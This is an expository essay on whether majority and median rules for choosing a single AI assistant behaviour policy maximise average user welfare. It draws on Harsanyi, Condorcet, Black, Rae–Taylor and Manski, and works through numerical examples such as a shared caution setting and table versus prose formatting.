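# Majority and median rules for setting AI behaviour: when they maximise users' welfare

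## Users who disagree, one policy, and what counts as welfare

Millions of people can use the same AI assistant, and they don't all want it to behave the same way. Its developer still has to give it a behaviour policy, a written or learned rule that determines how it responds to a kind of request. Two old ways to choose one policy are to follow the majority's preference or that of the user in the middle. Both come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, which Condorcet and Borda pioneered in eighteenth-century France. Whether the chosen policy also makes users as well off as possible on average depends on their preferences.

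Suppose an assistant has five users and a caution setting that must be the same for all of them. The setting runs from 0 to 10. At 0 the assistant answers without warnings, and at 10 it hedges or declines whenever it is in doubt. A novelist who asks about poisons wants 1, a nurse wants 2, a programmer 4, a parent 7 and a school administrator 9. Whichever number the developer picks, at least four of the five users don't get the setting they want.

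People can also disagree because some of them are wrong, and majority voting then has a different defence. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applies to factual questions, such as whether a certain drug dose is safe, on which the five might differ. The theorem, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of judging correctly and that voters err independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. With voters who are right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If voters are right less than half the time, larger groups do worse, and if they all copy a few opinion leaders, the extra votes barely improve accuracy.

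None of this helps with the caution setting. The nurse and the parent may each be right about what suits them, so there is no correct number for a majority to find, and a defence of majority voting has to rest on what users gain and lose. The discussion below concerns disagreements in preference like this one. These can be hard to separate from disagreements about facts (the parent may want 7 only because she overestimates how often the assistant gets things wrong), and current training methods tend to ignore the distinction. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual methods treat the people who judge a model's answers as interchangeable, and their conflicting judgments as noisy observations of one common truth. When people want different things, smoothing out this "noise" amounts to deciding whose preferences count.

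### Utility and welfare

A user's utility for an outcome is a number for how good that outcome is for her. How much the number means depends on whether the information behind it is ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal information is only about which option a user prefers, for example that the nurse prefers 2 to 7. Cardinal information also includes how strongly she prefers it. The size of the difference between her utilities for the two options is her intensity. A ballot paper provides only ordinal information, as does a single click on the better of two answers.

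The standard way to obtain cardinal information uses gambles, an approach that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the method, which we can apply to caution settings. We can assign the nurse's favourite setting, 2, a utility of 1 and her least favourite, 10, a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between 7 for certain and a gamble that yields 2 with probability p and 10 otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, her utility for 7 is 0.7. On this scale, the sizes of differences are meaningful as well as the rankings, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer.

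Welfare, in the utilitarian sense, is the average of all users' utilities. Suppose that a move from 2 to 7 lowers the nurse's utility from 1 to 0.7 and raises the parent's from 0.5 to 1. The two cancel out if we have only ordinal information, since one user is for the move and one is against it. With cardinal information, we can see that the move is an improvement, because it raises their average utility from 0.75 to 0.85. A rule that uses only ordinal information can miss such gains, and its distortion measures the worst-case loss. Some writers add utilities instead of averaging them, but Harsanyi (2008) notes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that this makes no difference when the number of people is fixed.

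### Harsanyi's argument for the average

The usual justification for measuring welfare by users' average utility, rather than by the utility of the worst-off user or some other summary, is a theorem from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Researchers who work on AI training also rely on it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi to justify its view that a reward model should learn the population's average utility.

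The theorem is about lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives it three premises. Each person's ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for that person, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. (Roughly, the ranking is complete and consistent, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes which of them is better.) The overall ranking, from better to worse for everyone taken together, obeys the same axioms. The last premise is a Pareto principle: a lottery that is at least as good for every person is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. From these premises it follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities represents the overall ranking:

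W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), with every weight positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have a proof for two people that needs hardly any mathematics. Put Ann's and Bob's utilities on scales from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Put the overall ranking on a scale as well, with 0 for the outcome where both have their worst and 1 for the outcome where both have their best. Let x be the overall value of an outcome that gives Ann utility a and Bob utility b. Now compare two coin tosses:

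- Heads gives Ann a and Bob b; tails gives both of them 0.
- Heads gives Ann a and Bob 0; tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b.

Ann faces the same chances in both tosses, and so does Bob, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good overall. The first is worth x/2. The second is worth half the value of "Ann a, Bob 0" plus half the value of "Ann 0, Bob b". When Bob stays at 0, the overall ranking must match Ann's, so the value of "Ann a, Bob 0" is some constant w times a. By the same reasoning, the value of "Ann 0, Bob b" is some constant v times b. Since the two tosses are equally good, x = wa + vb.

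One step in this proof assumes that Ann's outcome and Bob's can vary independently, but a shared caution setting gives both of them the same behaviour. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that ethical theory may consider merely possible situations. They add that the theorem survives without the assumption, though the algebra is harder and the weights are no longer unique. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), small violations of the Pareto principle still leave something close to a weighted sum.

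A weighted sum could favour the nurse over everybody else. It becomes an average only if the weights are equal, which requires a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

### Objections to the average

Impartiality makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's, and many economists have denied that it can. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem shaped modern social choice theory, wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The unit of the nurse's scale, for example, is arbitrary, so doubling it would fit her choices between gambles equally well. Her loss from the move to 7 would then be 0.6, while the parent's gain would still be 0.5, so the move would count as a loss of welfare instead of a gain.

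Harsanyi answered that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. What someone gets out of a situation depends on the situation and on her psychological make-up, so an observer can estimate it, with errors. He expected the errors to be worst for people from very different cultural and social backgrounds, but held that a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless. Ng also defends the comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Harsanyi's reply seems right, but the developer of an assistant with users in a hundred countries routinely has to make the comparisons he expected to be least accurate.

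Another objection to using an average is that it ignores how well-being is distributed. The average is the same whether two people have 5 units each or one has 10 and the other has none. John Rawls's maximin principle instead favours the option that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. Suppose the five users are equally well off when they get the setting they want, and each loses the same amount of utility for every step away from it. Maximin then selects 5, halfway between the settings the novelist and the administrator want, whatever the other three want.

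Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem does not rule out concern for how well-being is distributed. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, and they need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with well-being of 5 each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while two with 10 and 0 have about 3.2, so adding up utilities favours the equal outcome. This is prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to the worse off, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. Greaves considers the dispute largely verbal, arguing that "well-being" probably had no exact scale until decision theory offered one. Even so, a developer who measures utility another way, such as by satisfaction ratings, cannot assume that the theorem applies to the resulting numbers.

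Other critics reject the premise that the overall ranking must obey expected utility theory. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin for something only one of two people can have is fairer than giving it to one of them outright. A ranking that obeys the theory cannot rate the toss above both of its possible outcomes.

Finally, what a person prefers is not always good for her. The Stanford entry describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea, which is a problem for the Pareto principle if "better for" just means "preferred by". In a note to his 1955 paper, Harsanyi allowed readers to replace actual preferences with "true" ones, those a person would have with perfect information, logic and care, but no developer has data on those. If a user sets caution to 0 because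 warnings annoy him, and then acts on a wrong dose, his preference did not show what was good for him. Most results about majority and median rules nonetheless assume that utilities are comparable between users and count equally.

### Majority, median and Condorcet winner

Between two options, majority rule selects the one that more users prefer. In a vote between 4 and 7, the novelist, the nurse and the programmer prefer 4, and the parent and the administrator prefer 7, so 4 wins three to two.

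The median user is the one in the middle when users are ordered by ideal point, the setting each likes best. Here that is the programmer, at 4, with two users on either side. If the administrator's ideal point moved from 9 to 10, the median would still be 4.

Preferences are single-peaked when each user has one ideal point and likes settings less as they move away from it in either direction. The nurse's preferences are single-peaked if she prefers 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and so on up the scale, and also prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0. She may prefer 0 to 5 or 5 to 0. Another user accepts a straight answer or a flat refusal but cannot stand hedging, so he ranks 0 first, 10 second and 5 last, and his preferences are not single-peaked.

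A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. Setting 4 is one because the programmer, the parent and the administrator would vote for it over any lower setting, and the novelist, the nurse and the programmer would vote for it over any higher one. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is always a Condorcet winner. If preferences are not single-peaked, there may be no Condorcet winner. None of these definitions depends on how strongly people care, so 4 would still win if the administrator cared a hundred times as much as everyone else.

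### From comparisons to a policy

Much of an assistant's caution comes from training, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers rarely put it to a vote. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives every answer a score, so that differences in score predict the picks. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a user with utilities u picks answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))). The inverse temperature β measures how reliably choices follow utility. With a utility difference of 0.5, the user picks the better answer 62 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 99 per cent when β is 10. Standard fitting replaces the users' separate utilities with a single score for each answer. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce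 high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. When annotators disagree about warnings, their disagreement is therefore reduced to one difference in score between the hedged answer and the plain one, and training shifts the assistant towards the higher-scoring answer for everybody. Halpern and colleagues warn that under a weak penalty even a small difference in score can change the assistant's behaviour a lot. They also report that, with ample data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores rank answers by Borda score, the share of comparisons an answer wins against randomly drawn alternatives. This ranking need not match the ranking by average utility.

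## A majority vote between two behaviours

Suppose a developer must decide how an assistant presents comparisons, such as the prices of five phone plans. The assistant can write them out in sentences (behaviour A) or put them in a table (behaviour B), and every user will get the same format. For each user, let d be her utility from B minus her utility from A. The sign of d shows which format she prefers, and its size is the intensity of her preference.

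Majority rule picks B if more than half of the users have a positive d. With an odd number of users, this happens exactly when the median d is positive, since the middle user and everyone above her then prefer B. B gives higher welfare exactly when the mean d is positive, because the mean d equals the average utility from B minus the average utility from A.

Say there are five users. Three find tables slightly easier to scan and gain 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The other two use screen readers, software that reads text aloud, and struggle to follow tables that way, so they lose 0.4 and 0.5. In order, the values of d are −0.5, −0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The median is 0.1, so tables win three votes to two, but the mean is −0.1, so tables make users worse off on average.

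The same difference between median and mean arises in every vote between two options, even if the options don't lie on any scale. In *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) write that majority rule follows the median voter, whereas a utilitarian planner would follow the mean voter. Indifferent users have no reason to vote, so the result may not follow the median. For example, if one user gains from B and four don't care, B wins one to nil even though the median gain is 0. We therefore assume from here on that nobody is indifferent.

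The median of d differs from the median of users' utilities. In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, Manski and Mullahy consider judging policies by a quantile of people's utilities, such as the median, because this needs only ordinal utility. Choosing the behaviour with the higher median utility can still conflict with a majority vote. For example, three users might have utilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with sentences, and 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 with tables. Tables lower the median utility from 0.5 to 0.4, but two of the three users prefer them.

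A vote uses only the sign of each d, so unlike the mean, it doesn't depend on how we compare one user's utility with another's. A developer who doubts that such comparisons are possible can still hold a vote, but can't then claim that the result maximises welfare.

### When the two rules agree

Let p be the share of users who prefer B, G their average gain from it, and L the average loss of everyone else. Then

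mean of d = pG − (1 − p)L.

If every user gains or loses the same amount c, the mean is c(2p − 1), which is positive exactly when p is more than one half. In that case the majority always picks the option with the higher welfare. This also holds if some supporters of tables barely care while others care a great deal, as long as the average supporter has as much at stake as the average opponent. Only the averages appear in the formula, so when G equals L, the mean is G(2p − 1).

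The rules also agree if d has a symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve, wherever its centre lies. The mean and the median are then both at the centre, so they have the same sign. For example, the values −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 are symmetric about 0.2. The four supporters gain 0.3 on average and the one opponent loses 0.2, so average intensities are unequal, but the mean and the median are both 0.2. The rules still agree even if some users feel very strongly against B, provided that equally extreme users on the other side of the centre balance them. With symmetry, the rules also agree when choices are noisy, as they are in preference-based training.

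A majority vote can maximise welfare even when none of these conditions holds. Suppose the values are −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Intensities differ, supporters gain 0.4 on average while opponents lose 0.15, and the distribution is lopsided. The median is 0.1 and the mean is 0.18, so B wins the vote and also gives higher welfare. The larger group cares more on average, and the lopsidedness pulls the mean further from zero. Lopsidedness makes the vote pick the behaviour with lower welfare only when it pulls the mean to the opposite side of zero from the median.

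How often should we expect that? Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, calls a set of utilities "reasonable" for two options if the mean and median of d have the same sign. He admits that this may look like a heroic assumption, but argues that it is plausible in large populations. If users' utilities are independent random draws from a distribution in which the mean and median share a sign, then a large enough population will almost certainly have the same property. (Under further conditions, he extends the result to many options.)

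The theorem still needs an assumption, but about the distribution users are drawn from rather than the population itself. If most people gain slightly from tables and a few lose a lot, so that the distribution has a positive median and a negative mean, then a larger population makes it more likely that the majority will choose tables even though they lower total welfare. A developer with a hundred million users therefore still needs some reason to think that strong feelings aren't concentrated on one side.

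### When the majority is wrong

The formula for the mean also shows when a majority for B lowers welfare. It does so when the opponents' total loss is larger than the supporters' total gain, that is, when (1 − p)L > pG. Rearranged, the condition is

L/G > p/(1 − p).

Krishna and Morgan state the same condition with different symbols. They illustrate it with an electorate in which 51 per cent slightly prefer one candidate and 49 per cent strongly prefer the other. With a split that close, the losing side need only care about 4 per cent more, on average, than the winning side for the majority to be wrong. Larger majorities are harder to overturn:

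| Share preferring B | B lowers welfare if opponents' average loss, divided by supporters' average gain, exceeds |
|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Suppose there are 1,000 users and 600 of them gain 0.1 each from tables, for a total of 60. If the other 400 lose 0.15 each, which is 1.5 times what a supporter gains, their losses also total 60 and average welfare doesn't change. If they lose 0.2 each, their losses total 80 and average welfare falls by 0.02. With 900 supporters who gain 0.1 each, the total gain is 90, so the remaining 100 users would have to lose more than 0.9 each for average welfare to fall. That is nearly the whole scale if utilities run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the choice of a 90 per cent majority can lower average welfare only if its members gain less than about 0.11 on average.

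So the size of a majority is evidence about welfare, even if nobody has measured how much users care. A developer who is confident that opponents of a change don't care more than three times as much as its supporters can safely follow a majority of over 75 per cent. A majority of 52 per cent is almost no evidence. If she can estimate the ratio r = L/G, she can work out what share of the vote to require, because B raises welfare when p is greater than r/(1 + r). If opponents lose twice as much as supporters gain, the threshold is two-thirds. If they lose half as much, it is one-third, and ordinary majority rule would block some changes that would make users better off.

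A high ratio is plausible for tables, which are a small convenience to some users and an obstacle to those who use screen readers. It seems less likely for a choice between a warmer and a cooler tone, where there is less obvious reason for one group to care several times as much as the other. These are guesses, which a developer could check by asking a sample of users how much each behaviour matters to them.

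### How far the mean can lie from the median

Another guarantee of agreement uses only the mean and the standard deviation of d, a measure of spread equal to the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. As the title of O'Cinneide (1990), in *The Mean Is Within One Standard Deviation of Any Median*, announces, the two can never be further apart than that. Let μ be the mean, m the median and σ the standard deviation. The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

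|μ − m| ≤ average of |d − m| ≤ average of |d − μ| ≤ σ.

The first holds because μ − m is the average of d − m, in which positive and negative values can partly cancel, and dropping the minus signs can't make the average smaller. The second holds because the median is the point with the smallest average distance to all the users. If we move a point away from the median, it gets further from at least half of them by the distance we moved it, and closer to the rest by no more than that. The third holds because the average of a set of distances is never larger than the square root of the average of their squares.

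Pivato notes that majority rule and welfare must therefore agree whenever the mean of d is more than one standard deviation from zero. If the mean gain from tables is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the median lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so a majority prefers tables. In the example with two screen-reader users, the mean is −0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the two rules disagree.

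No smaller multiple of the standard deviation would be enough. Suppose 49 per cent of users gain 1 from B and 51 per cent lose 0.01. The mean gain is about 0.48, just under the standard deviation of about 0.50, yet a majority votes against B.

However, the guarantee misses most cases of agreement. When all intensities equal c, the majority is always right, but the mean is c(2p − 1) and the standard deviation is 2c√(p(1 − p)). For a majority in favour of B, the mean exceeds the standard deviation only when p is above roughly 85 per cent. A developer who relied on this test alone would distrust a correct 80 per cent majority.

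The bound is also odd to use in practice, since anyone who knows the mean of d already knows which option gives higher welfare and doesn't need a vote. It is more useful for showing where majority rule can go wrong, which is only where the average gain or loss is small compared with how much users differ. Errors there can still greatly reduce welfare. In the example with 49 and 51 per cent, users differ so much that the "small" average gain is nearly half a point on a scale where the keenest supporters gain 1, and the majority gives it up to avoid a loss of 0.01 for each of its members.

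### Rae and Taylor's defence of majority rule

So far we have considered a single decision in which preferences are known. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which voting rule people should choose before they know what they will vote on. He imagined a committee of n members that adopts a proposal if at least k of them support it. If k is 1, any member can get a proposal adopted alone, and if k is n, adoption requires unanimity. A member loses out when the committee rejects something she supports or adopts something she opposes. Rae assumed that each member is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, independently of the others.

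*Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves that simple majority rule is the only one of these rules that minimises a typical member's chance of not getting her way. For a member of a committee of five, the other four split evenly in 6 cases out of 16, and under majority rule her vote then decides the outcome. In the other 10 cases she is on the winning side half the time, so she gets her way with probability 11/16, or about 69 per cent. This falls to 62.5 per cent if adoption requires four votes, and to about 53 per cent if it requires all five.

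The result also follows more directly from the fact that majority rule puts the larger group on the winning side of every proposal. No other rule can satisfy more people on any single proposal, so none can satisfy more on average. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, point out that this argument works however much people's opinions are correlated, as long as every winner gains the same amount and every loser loses that amount.

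This last condition is the weakest point in the welfare argument for majority rule. Rae and Taylor count how often people get their way, which measures welfare only if getting one's way is always worth the same. Rae acknowledged in a footnote that his approach implies equally intense preferences on all issues, and he set aside the "problem of intensity" as theoretically intractable. A screen-reader user who wins five votes about the assistant's tone and loses the one about tables has got her way five times out of six, but she may be worse off than if she had lost those five and won the one about tables.

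Rae also discussed what he called positional preferences. A conservative, for example, may mind an unwanted change more than the failure of a change she wanted. Schmitz and Tröger, summarising the papers that followed Rae's, report that such asymmetries can make any qualified majority the best rule. This fits the threshold r/(1 + r) above. If an unwanted change harms people twice as much as a wanted one benefits them, the committee should require a two-thirds majority.

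Schmitz and Tröger's own model lets intensities vary. Nobody knows in advance which of two options she will prefer or how strongly, and at any given intensity she is equally likely to prefer either one. If users' utilities are also independent, majority rule gives everyone the highest expected utility among all rules that treat users alike and give them no reason to misreport their preferences. Intensities can turn out very unequal, but the condition of equal average intensity holds in expectation. Before the vote, a member of the larger camp has the same expected intensity as a member of the smaller one, so the larger camp can expect to have more at stake in total. The result also holds under one kind of correlation, in which the more a user likes an option, the more likely she thinks others are to like it too.

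Majority rule can fail to maximise welfare if people in the minority tend to care more. Suppose that whenever three users split two to one, each member of the pair has 1 unit of utility at stake and the lone dissenter has 3. Siding with the pair secures 2 units, and siding with the dissenter would secure 3. A rule that tosses a coin unless all three agree secures 2.5 on average, so each user, not knowing which side she will be on, should prefer the coin to majority rule. Always siding with the dissenter would do better still. Schmitz and Tröger describe a case in which such a rule outperforms the others, but they consider it fragile, because a user who knew that the other two disagreed with each other would do best to vote against her own preference.

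### What votes reveal about welfare

Developers often have votes or clicks but no measure of intensity. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) argues that without some restriction on people's utilities, we can learn nothing from a vote about which policy gives higher welfare. He criticises earlier writers for encouraging people to assume that the majority's choice maximises welfare. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely had called democracy "a sort of applied utilitarianism", on the theory that people who care little are less likely to vote. Krishna and Morgan defend a version of this idea for elections in which voting is voluntary and costly. Pivato, in the published version of his paper, had called it "a mild assumption" that the mean and median of d have the same sign.

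In one of his examples, B gives every user a utility of either 0 or 1, while A gives everyone something in between. A user then votes for B exactly when it would give her 1, so if 60 per cent vote for B, the welfare from B is 0.6. But we learn nothing from the vote about the welfare from A, which could be 0.2 or 0.9.

Manski seems to have the better of this argument where a developer has no evidence about intensities. Pivato's theorems are about populations whose utilities come from distributions of the right kind, and whether users' utilities do is the very thing in doubt. But Manski also asks what a developer could conclude with a little more information. Suppose A is already in use, so that she can measure how well users fare under it, and B is new. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everybody votes for the option she prefers. Someone who votes for B must get more from it than she now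 gets from A, and at most 1. Someone who votes for A must get less from B than she now gets, and at least 0. Let s be the average current utility of those who vote for B, and t that of those who vote for A. Averaging over both groups gives

ps < welfare under B < p + (1 − p)t.

Suppose 60 per cent of users vote for tables, and these users currently have an average utility of 0.5, while the other 40 per cent have an average of 0.8. Current welfare is then 0.62, and welfare with tables is between 0.30 and 0.92. It would be near 0.30 if the supporters gained almost nothing and the opponents lost all their utility, and near 0.92 if the supporters gained as much as possible and the opponents lost almost nothing. Unless the vote is unanimous, the range includes current welfare, so we can't tell which behaviour is better even if we know exactly how users fare now and have a full count of votes.

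Manski works out which policy the developer should choose under several standard criteria for decisions under uncertainty. Under maximin, she picks the policy with the best worst case for average welfare. She therefore always keeps A, because B might be worse than what users have now. This would rule out any change that even one user opposes. Under minimax regret, she picks the policy that minimises the most welfare she could miss out on. She could miss out on up to 0.92 − 0.62 = 0.30 by keeping sentences, and up to 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32 by switching to tables. Under this criterion she should therefore keep sentences, even though 60 per cent of users voted against them.

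In general, minimax regret picks B if its share of the vote is greater than current welfare. Here the share is 0.60 and current welfare is 0.62, so it does not pick B. A Bayesian developer, who assigns probabilities to the possible values, reaches the same decision if her expected value for B is the midpoint of the range. Majority rule, by contrast, always uses a threshold of one half. The better off users already are, the more they can lose from a change and the less they can gain, so the more support the change needs. If current welfare is 0.3, a new behaviour with 40 per cent of the vote should replace the old one. Manski knows of no existing voting procedure that works like this. Fixed requirements of three-fifths or two-thirds, like majority rule, ignore how well off people are under the status quo.

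The method requires considerable knowledge about utilities. To calculate the range, the developer must link users' votes to their current utilities. Calculating the threshold requires only average current welfare and the share of the vote. But both depend on a scale whose ends mean the same for every user, with 0 as the worst that either behaviour could do to anyone and 1 as the best. Manski models such a scale on the quality-adjusted life year, a measure in health economics that usually sets 0 at death and 1 at perfect health, though some studies score conditions worse than death below 0.

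The choice of endpoints can decide the outcome. Suppose the developer realises that an unsuitable answer could leave a user much worse off than she had assumed, as low as −1 on the original scale. If she rescales welfare so that −1 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1, current welfare of 0.62 becomes 0.81. Even though users' preferences are unchanged, a new behaviour with 70 per cent of the vote would pass on the old scale and fail on the new one.

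## The median user on a single scale

Many behaviours come in more than two versions. Even if the developer allows only whole numbers, the caution setting has eleven options and 55 possible votes between pairs of them. If preferences are single-peaked, Black's theorem means the developer needs only each user's ideal point to find the option that would beat every other in a majority vote. Whether that option also gives the highest welfare depends on how quickly users lose utility as the setting moves away from their ideal points.

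Suppose some of the five users change their minds. The novelist still wants 1 and the nurse 2, but the programmer now wants 3, the parent 4 and the administrator 10. The median ideal point is 3 and the mean is 4.

### Black's theorem

To prove the theorem for an odd number of users, let m be the median ideal point and x any higher setting. The median user and everyone below her have ideal points at or below m. Moving from m up to x takes the setting further above each of their ideal points, so they all prefer m. They form a majority, so m beats x. If x is lower than m, the median user and everyone above her prefer m for the same reason.

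In a vote between 3 and 6, for example, the novelist, the nurse and the programmer are certain to choose 3, and the administrator chooses 6. The parent's ideal point of 4 lies between the two options, so single-peakedness doesn't determine which she prefers, but the proof doesn't depend on her vote.

If the number of users is even, there are two median users. No option can then defeat either of their ideal points, or any setting in between, but ties are possible. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, notes that the chair has to break ties in Black's committees.

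According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), in a memoir of the economist and statistician Harold Hotelling, the theorem grew out of Hotelling's work on where competing firms locate, with later contributions from Howard Bowen in 1943, Black in 1948 and Anthony Downs in 1957. On Vlek's reading, Black mainly wanted a quick way to find the winner. A developer can use the theorem for the same purpose, by asking each user for her favourite setting instead of holding the 55 votes. Under these conditions, if one setting beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third, so majority preferences can't form a cycle.

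Black expected single-peaked preferences in some important practical problems, and Vlek gives numerical quantities such as the legal school-leaving age as the typical case. The length of an answer and the number of questions an assistant asks before starting a task seem similar. If the developer offers only a few points on the scale, say 0, 5 and 10, the theorem still applies, but to users' favourites among those three.

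As Vlek points out, the shape of the preference curves does not affect the result, as long as each has a single peak. We can therefore use Black's theorem to identify the winner of the vote without knowing anything about welfare. To compare the winner with the setting that maximises welfare, we have to assume more about the curves.

### When every step costs the same

A user's loss is the utility she gives up because the setting isn't at her ideal point. Users may differ in how much utility they would have at their ideal points, but those amounts don't change with the setting. The setting with the lowest average loss therefore gives the highest welfare.

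The simplest assumption is that every user loses one unit of welfare for each step between the setting and her ideal point. If we start at 0 and raise the setting one step at a time, each step gains one unit for every user whose ideal point is still ahead and loses one unit for every user whose ideal point we have already reached. Total welfare rises as long as more users are ahead than behind, which is until we reach the median. Each step is in effect a vote between two behaviours in which everyone has the same amount at stake, and we have seen that the majority's choice always maximises welfare in such votes.

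With the setting at 3, the five users' distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7, for a total of 11. With the setting at the mean, 4, they are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 6, for a total of 12. The proof doesn't require the ideal points to be symmetric, and here they are far from it. If the scale went up to 100 and the administrator wanted 100, the best setting would still be 3.

Equal stakes among users do matter. Suppose the administrator loses five units per step while the others still lose one. Moving from 3 to 4 then adds three units of loss across the novelist, the nurse and the programmer, and removes six across the parent and the administrator. Each further step adds four units and removes five, so welfare keeps rising up to 10. The total loss is 39 at a setting of 3, 36 at 4 and 30 at 10.

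The best setting in this case is the weighted median. To find it, we order users by ideal point, weight each by her loss per step, and choose the point with no more than half the total weight on either side. The administrator has five of the nine units of weight, so the weighted median is her ideal point, though 3 still wins in a vote.

Unequal stakes cause trouble only when strong feelings are concentrated on one side of the median user. If the novelist loses five units per step, the nurse one, the programmer two, the parent four and the administrator one, the total is 13. Six units lie below 3 and five above it, both less than half, so the ordinary median is still best.

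Stakes can also depend on the direction of the error. An unwanted step of caution might reduce any user's welfare by two units, because it makes the assistant less useful, while a missing step reduces it by only one. Raising the setting is then worthwhile only while more than two-thirds of users want it raised, which is the threshold r/(1 + r) from the vote between two behaviours, with r equal to 2. In the example, the best setting falls to 2, with a total loss of 13, compared with 14 at the median. Voting can therefore select the wrong setting even when the same error harms every user equally.

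### When distant settings hurt more

Studies of voting usually assume that loss equals squared distance. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, describe this as the standard model in political science. A user one step from her ideal point loses 1, one two steps away loses 4, and one seven steps away loses 49.

The best setting is then the mean. Let μ be the mean ideal point, σ the standard deviation of the ideal points and t one user's ideal point. For any setting x, we can write x − t as (x − μ) + (μ − t). If we square this and average over all users, the cross term disappears, because deviations from the mean average out to zero. What remains is

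average loss at x = σ² + (x − μ)².

The first term is the variance of the ideal points, which the developer can't change by choosing a different setting. The second term is zero only when the setting is at the mean. In the example, the total squared distance is 50 at the mean of 4 and 55 at the median of 3. The average losses are 10 and 11, and the difference of 1 is the squared gap between the mean and the median.

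The mean maximises welfare here because a small policy change now matters more to users who are further from the policy. At a setting of 3, a tiny increase of size h would reduce the administrator's loss by about 14h, since she is seven steps away, and the parent's by about 2h. It would increase the novelist's loss by about 4h and the nurse's by about 2h, and barely affect the programmer, who is already at her ideal point. The administrator's gain therefore exceeds the novelist's and the nurse's combined losses, although her welfare isn't weighted more heavily. Anyone who thinks that users with unusual wishes don't suffer more than others from an ordinary policy should reject squared loss.

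If squared loss is right and the administrator also has higher stakes, the best setting is the weighted mean. It moves up gradually as her stakes grow, while the weighted median jumps from one user's ideal point to the next:

| Administrator's stakes, relative to each other user's | Winner of the vote | Best setting if loss is distance | Best setting if loss is squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
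| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 7.9 |

Gershkov and colleagues note that users gain nothing by exaggerating their ideal points when the median is chosen. If a developer who believed in squared loss averaged the reported ideal points instead of holding a vote, each user could pull the average towards her own ideal point by exaggerating.

### At most twice the loss

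With squared loss and equal stakes, the median's average loss is at most twice the lowest possible. The median's loss is σ² plus the squared gap between the median and the mean, and that gap is never more than one standard deviation, so the loss is at most 2σ². Gershkov and colleagues attribute the limit on the gap to a 1932 paper by Hotelling and Leonard Solomons, and conclude that majority voting always achieves at least 50 per cent of the best possible welfare. They set utility to zero at the ideal point and count welfare as a negative number, so "50 per cent" means twice the lowest possible loss.

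The median performs worst when users split into two camps of almost equal size. Suppose three users want 0 and two want 10. The total squared distance is 200 from the median of 0 and 120 from the mean of 4, which is the minimum, so the median's loss is 1.67 times the minimum. For any odd number n of users, the worst arrangement puts the smallest possible majority at one point and everyone else at another, and the ratio is 2n/(n + 1). It is about 1.98 with 101 users and approaches 2 as n grows. *A sharper bound of the Hotelling–Solomons inequality* (Maruyama, 2024) likewise bounds the gap between mean and median by an amount that depends on the number of observations and is always below one standard deviation. Mallows (1990) showed that the gap equals a full standard deviation only when half the population is at one point and half at another. The ratio is then exactly 2 if the developer treats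 one of those two points as the median, although every point between them is also a median.

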